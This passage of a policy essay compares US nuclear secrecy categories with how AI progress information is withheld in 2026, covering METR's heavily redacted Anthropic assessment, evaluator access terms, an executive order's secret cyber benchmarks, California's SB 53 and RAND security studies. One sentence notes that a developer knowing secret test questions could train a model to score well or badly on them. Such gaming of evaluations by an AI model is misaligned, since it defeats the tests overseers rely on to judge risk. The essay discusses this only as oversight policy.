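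The NRC's use of SGI can also keep the public out of decisions even when no one disputes it. In November 2004, the NRC invited companies to comment on draft security measures for transporting certain quantities of radioactive material, but withheld the drafts from everyone else as SGI (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2004). Publishing the measures might well have helped a thief. But the companies had to pay for the measures, so they had a reason to ask for weaker ones, and towns along the routes could not argue for stronger ones.

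Two watchdog groups objected to the broader SGI rule that the NRC proposed in 2005. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2005), which had investigated security at nuclear plants since the mid-1990s, opposed the expansion of controls. OMB Watch called the proposal extremely vague, predicted that it would hide vast amounts of information and wanted a way to appeal SGI designations. Section 147 already let courts review these designations, but lawsuits are slow and expensive. Like the comments on DOE's first draft in 1983, the groups' objections were predictions about a proposed rule, not evidence of how the NRC used it.

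### How the agencies treat violations

Violating sections 147 and 148 can bring severe penalties, but the audits mostly describe milder responses. The NRC treats an SGI release reported to its building security division as a "security infraction", the same category as negligently losing a badge or failing to escort a visitor who has no clearance. The division had records of 54 SGI releases, and the 2012 auditors do not mention a fine or prosecution for any of them. Los Alamos handled the unauthorized reviewer through a security inquiry and a personnel investigation.

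These cases involved careless or confused insiders, and only a willful violation is a crime, so prosecutions were unlikely. The cases also provide little evidence of how the NRC treats the companies it regulates or people who publish SGI deliberately.

The criminal provisions have also affected critics of the NRC. In *Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian*, Brian (2004) complained to an NRC conference that the agency's general counsel had threatened to prosecute her organization for revealing SGI. This is one side's account, and her organization was publicly arguing with the NRC over whether nuclear plants were ready for a serious attack. Still, the threat was credible, since the NRC's rules bind anyone who acquires SGI. A small nonprofit might well keep quiet about a weakness in a plant's defenses rather than risk a trial, even if a jury might not convict it.

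### Labels that do not rest on a statute

Sections 147 and 148 limit what officials can restrict, so one might expect officials to overuse labels that have no such limits. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, examined the best known of these labels, DOE's "Official Use Only" and the Department of Defense's "For Official Use Only". Both departments reserved the label for information that fit a FOIA exemption and whose release could cause foreseeable harm, which is a much less demanding standard than the adverse effect test.

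GAO found that the departments did not require training in how to use the labels or check how employees used them, so officials could not be sure that staff were marking and handling documents correctly. These gaps make errors likely, but they do not show how many documents carried the label without good reason.

A few months later, in June 2006, GAO reached a very different view of DOE's classified documents. It described DOE's classification system as effective but warned that recent changes in oversight could weaken it. The Center for Effective Government's *Reports Show the Good and Bad in Agency Classification Procedures* (2006) notes that GAO praised DOE's "systematic training, comprehensive guidance, and rigorous oversight" but criticized the Defense Department for poor oversight of its classified information.

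In the same year, DOE managed one kind of secrecy well and another badly, so general carelessness at the department cannot explain the difference. The Defense Department's record suggests that formal legal rules don't explain it either, since its classification system also had detailed rules and GAO still found it inconsistent. Training, guidance and supervision probably matter more than whether a label has a statute behind it. UCNI has written guidance and tested reviewers, which should make it more reliable than Official Use Only. SGI had a statute behind it, but in 2012 the NRC's list of SGI designators was badly kept.

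Officials also use the weaker labels for security information that may not qualify as SGI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *National Special Security Event for the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) is a public notice about a withheld document that advised research and test reactors to be especially vigilant during a summit in Washington. The NRC withheld the document as Official Use Only because it contained physical security information. To qualify as SGI under section 147, information must reveal a particular licensee's detailed measures, and a general warning might not do so. The NRC did at least publish the document's title and its reason for withholding it.

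The NRC was less open about Nuclear Fuel Services, a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the Navy's reactors. In March 2006 a solution of highly enriched uranium leaked there and could have caused an uncontrolled chain reaction. The public did not learn of the leak until 2007, because the NRC had been withholding documents about the plant under an Official Use Only policy meant to protect sensitive information about naval fuel.

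Section 147 would have made it harder to withhold the leak report. A report of a leak is not a security measure, so the NRC could have withheld as SGI only the parts that revealed how the plant protected its uranium. UCNI might have covered some of the plant's design, but an official would have had to connect each deletion to theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production. The case supports the view that a statute restrains officials, but it is only one case, and it became known because it went badly.

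The claim that officials overuse the weaker labels more is plausible but unproven, because nobody has compared a sample of SGI or UCNI documents with a sample of Official Use Only documents. A mistaken UCNI label can do more damage than a mistaken Official Use Only label. In the Idaho case, calling the records UCNI gave DOE a new legal argument for withholding them, although the court never ruled on it. Stamping them Official Use Only would not have helped DOE resist the court's order, because that label gives an agency no additional ground for withholding under FOIA.

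## How sensitive AI progress information is restricted in 2026

NRC or DOE officials who restrict a document under section 147 or 148 must connect it to a subject and a harm that Congress named, and a judge can review their decision. Most sensitive information about AI progress belongs to private companies, which can withhold it by not publishing it. What outsiders learn depends mainly on the terms companies set for independent evaluators, an executive order on government access to new models, and a California law on safety disclosures.

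### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees worked on the project at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

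METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence for this estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

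METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

### Anthropic's control over the evidence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team worked in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic could require the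 team to redact certain sensitive findings.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

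Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". This test is much looser than the adverse effect test, because it sets no minimum for how likely or large the acceleration must be. The test also did not bind Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information for any reason.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that publication could accelerate other developers, is plausible for at least some of the material. A rival that learned which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome might know where to assign its own researchers. An estimate of past algorithmic progress would help a rival less, since it would reveal Anthropic's pace but not its methods. But a company that wanted to avoid speeding up a dangerous race would probably redact much the same passages as one that wanted to protect its lead, so the redactions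 are poor evidence of Anthropic's motive. No one can test whether publication would have accelerated other developers, because the information stayed secret.

The redactions make METR's conclusions hard to check. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have reached a different figure from the same evidence, particularly for AI's share of the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a little like the log of deletions that the judge ordered in the Idaho reactor case, except that no judge can compare the table with the unredacted original.

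Anthropic also controlled which questions METR could investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, which would have examined how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. METR disclosed the change, but a less open evaluator might not have.

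METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free during the project. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, a concern that a judge in a FOIA case does not have. An evaluator that Anthropic turned away would have no one to appeal to, whereas an expert who needs SGI for an NRC hearing can challenge a refusal before the presiding official.

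### Two versions of one risk report

METR's access also let it compare a public statement with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

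The public statement was not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out an uncertainty that bears on whether the company had reached one of its own safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

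Knowing that the true figure might be slightly above two probably would not have helped a rival build anything. If a rule like the minimum restrictions rule in sections 147 and 148 had applied to Anthropic, critics would have had good grounds to object to the omission.

### Requests for the full report

Even with the redactions, the November assessment gave outsiders information they could not have gotten elsewhere. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from a single jump. He thought the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the report would not have been available otherwise, and he urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the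 rest.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was the first to ask for the full report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on November 27, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

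Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

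Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's explanation is a reason not to publish the evidence, but rivals would learn nothing from a copy that the committee kept secret. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, although White's letter does not mention them. In the nuclear case, Congress addressed committee access in advance, since neither section authorizes an agency to withhold information from the relevant congressional committees. Those clauses apply to US agencies and committees, so they would not have helped Byrne, but they show that a legislature can reserve access for itself when it creates a category of restricted information.

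### OpenAI's agreements with evaluators

OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on November 16. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which also signed the accord, says that companies pledged in it to partner with outside auditors or evaluators.

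Mowshowitz thought the assessors were credible but their access was too limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz judged that these agreements did not do that. The accord gave Altman's critics a standard for judging the agreements, but OpenAI could plausibly satisfy it while giving less access than he had promised.

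OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text, which gives outsiders another way to track progress. The release is not directly comparable with what Anthropic withheld, but it shows that a company can choose to publish internal progress data.

### What Executive Order 14409 keeps secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order is mostly about computer security, but Section 3 covers new AI models. It sets up two arrangements, only one of which the order describes as classified.

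The classified arrangement is a process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The usual access rules for classified information apply, and officials can share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Someone refused access could ask for declassification or sue under FOIA, but judges seldom overrule the government about classified information.

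There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry US officials most. But with secret tests, a company may learn that its model is over the threshold but not exactly where the threshold is.

Classifying the government's tests of an AI model does not classify what the developer knows about that model. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A developer that runs its own tests can publish the results unless it has agreed not to.

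The other arrangement is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. Officials had until August 1 to design the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

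The White House declined to publish the framework. The order does not call the framework classified or require its publication. Government access to companies' models is subject to "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements", among other protections. These terms would justify keeping an unreleased model secret, but they do not obviously justify withholding the general rules under which companies hand models over.

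Those rules matter to people outside the arrangement. Trusted partners get early access to powerful models, so a hospital network or a security company would want to know how to become one. Smaller developers would want to know what the government can do with a model during the 30 days. Some details, such as how agencies store the models, could help a thief, but officials could remove those details and publish the rest, as DOE and the NRC already do with their documents.

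The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency either.

Because agencies covered by FOIA had to design the framework, someone could request a copy. The agencies could not rely on the exemption that protects UCNI, because it requires a statute and the framework comes from an executive order. They might claim the exemption for confidential commercial information, but it would fit a company's secrets better than the government's own procedures. They could also classify the framework if its disclosure would damage national security. The order gives nobody a right to sue, but a judge could review a refusal under FOIA.

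The order would do little to control or reveal the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, because the government tests whether a model is good at cyber operations, not how fast a company's research is moving. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety toward protecting AI from outside threats.

### What California lets developers redact

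California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, comes closest to a legal test for withholding AI safety information. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

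A developer can redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The word "necessary" makes this rule somewhat like the minimum restrictions rule, but it is much broader than the adverse effect test because it covers trade secrets. Under California law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Most unpublished algorithmic insights would qualify, and a speed-up metric might. By contrast, DOE's rules forbid officials from using the UCNI label to restrain competition.

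The developer applies the test itself, without advance review by a state official. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and because of the five-year rule, the evidence should still exist at that point. The public cannot sue to see the redacted text. The act also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities, so they could report one they thought a redaction concealed.

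Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Officials can therefore learn about risks from unreleased models, but the act does not specifically require developers to report how much AI is accelerating their research. A company could probably leave out that figure unless its own risk assessment relied on it.

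SB 53's redaction rule probably did not apply to METR's November assessment, because the law does not require a developer to publish an outside evaluator's report. If it had applied, Anthropic would have had to explain why each redaction was necessary, and calling the material a trade secret might well have been enough.

SB 53 is probably still in force. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Executive Order 14409 does not address state AI laws.

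### The lack of a federal category

No federal law appears to create a category like Safeguards Information for unclassified AI information that private developers hold. Trade secret law punishes people who steal a training method, and export controls can stop a company from sending some technology abroad. The Controlled Unclassified Information program covers information that the government holds or that someone else holds on its behalf. None of these generally requires a company to keep its own research secret from the American public, or gives an independent expert a way to ask for it.

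NRC rules require a nuclear utility to protect its guard plan, whether or not secrecy suits the utility. Anthropic may withhold its estimates of algorithmic progress, but it could also publish them at any time to impress investors or attract researchers. If publishing such estimates would help other developers build dangerous systems faster, the public currently depends on each company's continued willingness to withhold them.

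## What studies say about applying nuclear secrecy rules to AI

No published proposal appears to use SGI or UCNI as a model for AI. Writers who draw lessons from nuclear secrecy usually focus on classification. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats model weights and research ideas as the core sensitive information in AI and compares them with the design details of nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists possible legal precedents for protecting algorithmic secrets, including classified information, the born secret doctrine, prior restraint, export controls and the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government keep patent applications secret.

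The closest these studies come to discussing SGI or UCNI is a footnote in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which mentions that the Atomic Energy Act also covers some unclassified nuclear information. The paper's main argument is based on Restricted Data. Any conclusion about an AI version of SGI or UCNI is therefore an inference from work on related problems, such as how an AI company can protect its techniques and whether Congress could classify AI research.

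### Why techniques are harder to protect than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what protecting AI techniques would involve. The paper, from the nonprofit research organization RAND, extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They judged which attacks were feasible for adversaries of different abilities and how well security measures would stop them. The researchers compared the two sets of judgments to find where their draft protections were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and reviewed research on AI security and past thefts of intellectual property.

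The study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen training method could improve every model they train afterward, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and the earlier framework requires this at its second level and above. But insights are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and staff need many of them for their daily work. The most valuable insights are also not always the most complicated. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough for one person to explain to another.

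The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, which extends the need-to-know rule by dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalization is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Leo Szilard made much the same complaint about the wartime bomb project. AI tools add a newer problem, because a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase might accidentally reveal one team's secrets to another.

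### Five levels of protection

The study defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable adversary than the last. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Adversary | Resources for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
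| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal compartments, screening of new hires, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state intelligence services | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, isolated facilities, no remote work on protected insights |

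Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels ordinary good practice. Level 3 would noticeably constrain daily work, but defense contractors already follow similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates, and the researchers think some of the measures might be impossible without government help. For example, a company cannot grant a security clearance or search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has recruited a job applicant. It might also need government help to get a secure facility accredited, which can take years. The researchers therefore advise companies that may eventually need these levels to start planning now.

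The nuclear categories fit this scale only roughly. UCNI's access rules are closest to level 2, because they require a need to know but no background check. SGI requires screening like level 3's, and its stand-alone computer rule resembles level 4's isolated networks. Neither requires the clearances of level 5. A category that copied either set of rules would therefore probably not keep an algorithmic insight from a determined foreign intelligence service, even if every company complied.

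A secrecy rule could stop a company from publishing an insight when publication suits the company, which good security cannot do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights should stay secret, and they address companies' own security measures rather than regulation.

The levels rest on expert judgment, and most of the experts were security specialists. The study lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that expensive physical protections were worthwhile, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential against states. The workshop therefore provides better evidence about what might stop a spy than about how much secrecy an AI laboratory could adopt before its research suffered.

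### Making companies comply

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, also from RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how other American industries get companies to follow security standards. They say they compared seven sets of security rules, though their overview lists eight. The rules cover fields such as chemicals, electricity, health records and nuclear power. They also reviewed earlier research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

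They identified four elements that such a system needs:

- leadership and institutional capacity, including legal authority and expert staff
- security requirements that tell companies what to protect and how well
- compliance verification, such as audits and incident reports
- enforcement mechanisms, such as fines or the loss of a license

Systems with a weak element tended to have more security gaps. For example, the electricity industry ran a voluntary program for years, but some companies did not fully follow its standards. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.

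The NRC's practices illustrate several of these elements. It requires plants to report performance indicators and security events, then focuses inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It can modify, suspend or revoke a license, and it publishes its enforcement actions. It seeks public comment on proposed rules and estimates their cost. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that the NRC has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

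Much of the NRC's power over utilities comes from the license, since a company cannot run a reactor without one. American AI developers don't need a license to train or release a model, and Mitch and colleagues concede that effective ways to enforce rules may be hard to find in a largely unregulated industry. Congress could still authorize fines, but the original $100,000 maximum in sections 147 and 148 would mean little to a leading AI company. In the mandatory system Mitch and colleagues sketch, penalties for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap tied to revenue.

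The studies' evidence on verification matters most for a category of controlled AI information. The Department of Defense once let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found missing safeguards and poor protection of Controlled Unclassified Information, which includes UCNI. SGI rules leave employee screening largely to the companies. If Congress copied that arrangement for AI, it would need to pay for inspectors to check the results.

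Comparing the two RAND studies shows another weakness in the mandatory system, which would place the strictest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, a company could match such a model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and would drop into a less demanding tier. The rule might therefore require less protection for better algorithmic secrets. Regulators could correct for this only if they knew roughly what those secrets were.

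Mitch and colleagues could not determine which system produces the best security, because little performance data is public. Few of their interviewees worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025. The researchers draw good and bad lessons from the older systems, and acknowledge that some features may reflect political bargains rather than deliberate design.

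### Legal authority and speed

Neither RAND study establishes that the government could lawfully order a company to keep its own research secret. In their legal analysis, Mark and Scher consider that question for a full classification system, and they also examine a requirement that developers get approval before releasing models. They call both policies sound and want lawmakers to write them so that courts will uphold them.

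Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the power to classify AI research and that only Congress can grant it. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to reject a federal plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal. The end of the *Chevron* doctrine further weakens an agency's position. A president might try to rely on the Defense Production Act, as a 2023 order on AI, since revoked, did. But Mark and Scher point out that Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict access to them.

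They see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent because Congress used it to put a whole field of research under an agency's control, including work by universities and private companies. Sections 147 and 148 may be an even better precedent for writing a law that can survive this kind of challenge. The sections name the subjects an agency can restrict and the harm it must find, so a judge can compare the agency's decision with the text. A law that told an agency only to protect "sensitive AI research" would leave much more open to dispute.

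The other problem is that rulemaking is slow. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before an agency proposes it. Public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take up to 90 more. An agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more companies needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 with the final review included. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures.

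The UCNI rulemaking supports their worry that rulemaking is too slow for AI, but not their remedy of skipping public comment. DOE took two years to get from its first draft to a final rule. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, so an AI rule that took as long could be badly out of date on the day it took effect. But without public comment, DOE might well have adopted something close to its overbroad first draft.

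Congress could let an AI agency act by order, as sections 147 and 148 allow. The agency could then restrict information immediately when the need is urgent and seek comment on a permanent rule afterward. Mark and Scher also describe existing exceptions for military matters and for cases where an agency has "good cause" to skip comment.

Free speech is a harder obstacle. Mark and Scher expect that enforcing secrecy on AI research would involve prior restraints, and that the government would face the same heavy burden of proof as in *The Progressive*. Courts had hard evidence of what nuclear weapons do, but when the two wrote in 2025, there was nothing comparable for AI. They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights. If they are right, the government would have the most trouble restricting algorithmic insights,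 which are also the hardest to contain by other means.

### A treaty that would restrict research itself

*Article VIII* of a proposed treaty goes much further than any of these models. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. The article designates five kinds of work as Restricted Research:

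- better or more efficient methods for creating frontier models
- training methods that are decentralized or suited to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each activity as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and prevent banned research, and no country could fund, teach or publish banned work. SGI and UCNI rules limit who may see certain information, whereas this article would make it unlawful to produce some information at all.

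The article also has nothing like the adverse effect test. It would restrict a more efficient chip design because of its subject, and no one would have to show how the design would contribute to a particular harm. This approach is closer to Restricted Data than to either unclassified category. The international body could also change the definitions through a process set out elsewhere in the treaty, which resembles the open-ended power in DOE's 1983 draft.

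The drafters have a reason to want flexibility, since a fixed list of techniques could miss the next important approach. They point out in their notes that AlphaGo, among the most advanced AI systems in 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages of development that people now use to describe language models. But if officials can extend the list at will, researchers have little idea of what they may safely work on.

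Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He lists 28 possible ways governments could check compliance with such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed at AI companies and government review of papers before publication. He ranks them informally and warns that some may be undesirable.

Scher also cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-center chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need bigger and more visible tests. Officials could also focus on the people with the relevant skills. He estimates there are thousands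 or tens of thousands of them.

These figures suggest that a government could oversee what known AI companies do with their insights but could not prevent others from discovering the same things. UCNI rules avoid this problem by covering only government information. An AI category that covered privately developed insights would have this problem from the start, and the discoveries would increasingly come from AI systems as well as people.

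### The case against nuclear models

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison with nuclear technology altogether. It mainly argues against an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear programs. The essay gives three reasons, which apply much more strongly to some kinds of AI information than to others.

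One objection to applying nuclear secrecy rules to AI is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear technology has few important uses, but businesses, hospitals and armies can all use the same AI model. This is a serious objection to the proposed treaty and to any broad category of controlled algorithmic insights, because a cheaper training method would help a hospital as much as a weapons program. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call it highly contested whether society gains more from spreading general improvements or from controlling them. The objection has little force against a category limited to the security details of data centers, such as alarm layouts, because these have no medical uses and hiding them doesn't stop anyone from using AI.

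The essay's second reason is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep away from most people. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Mark and Scher mention that the Restricted Data system may have indirectly helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, but the scarcity of bomb material may explain much of why there are so few.

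SGI and UCNI, however, are information that anyone can copy, so the lack of a scarce material does not rule out restricting some kinds of information. It matters more whether outsiders could work out the information for themselves. Capable researchers may well rediscover a training method, often with only a few chips, but nobody can deduce a data center's guard schedule from published science. The second reason therefore also counts mainly against restricting algorithmic insights.

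The third reason is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. This is a good argument against keeping AI techniques secret for decades, as the government has done with weapons designs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give their owners an advantage for only weeks. But a restriction that expired quickly, like the one on spent fuel shipment schedules, could still be useful, and AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can gain time.

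The essay recommends alternatives such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for using a technology safely. Such bodies could replace a global AI inspectorate, but they would not determine who may see a laboratory's security plan.

A speed-up metric would pass all three tests fairly easily. It has few uses beyond measurement, outsiders cannot calculate it well without a company's internal data, and it becomes less useful to a rival as newer figures replace it. The best argument against restricting it is that it is useful for oversight.

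## What an AI category would have to specify

Congress could not create an AI category by copying section 147 or 148 and replacing the nuclear terms. Section 147 depends on federal licenses that AI developers don't have, and DOE applies section 148 only to government information. Some of the best protections against overuse exist only in DOE's regulations, so the department could remove them. The table lists eleven things a new statute would need to settle and the feature or failure of the nuclear system that suggests each one.

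| Requirement | Reason in the nuclear record |
|---|---|
| A statute | FOIA's third exemption protects only what a statute covers |
| A closed list of subjects | DOE's 1983 draft let officials restrict information that the rule did not describe |
| A harm test that names acts | The adverse effect test rules out embarrassment and lost profits as reasons for secrecy |
| Power over private holders | SGI rules bind companies, but mostly through their NRC licenses |
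| Access by background check | The NRC protects SGI without requiring clearances |
| An exemption for what is already public | Libraries could not have searched their shelves for UCNI |
| Forbidden purposes | DOE bans using the UCNI label to hide errors, but only by regulation |
| Access for Congress, evaluators and whistleblowers | Outside experts can dispute a refusal of SGI only in NRC hearings |
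| Trained reviewers | Some of the NRC's SGI designators did not know they had the job |
| Court review | DOE designated records as UCNI after losing a lawsuit over them |
| An end date | Neither section sets one |

### Acting before Congress does

Officials who see an urgent danger may not want to wait for a statute. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported in December that the NSA had told AI laboratories to stop this research while it considered tighter restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused it and that the rules under consideration could let the agency see findings first.

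The government apparently got this pause without a new law or a public rulemaking. But outsiders had no draft to comment on, and some had objections worth hearing. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that if researchers can't look for weaknesses, consumers, businesses and the government could be more exposed to attack. Davies made a similar argument about nuclear security in 1983.

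Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for reviewing new models, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. This kind of secrecy helps large companies because they know the rules and their smaller competitors have to guess.

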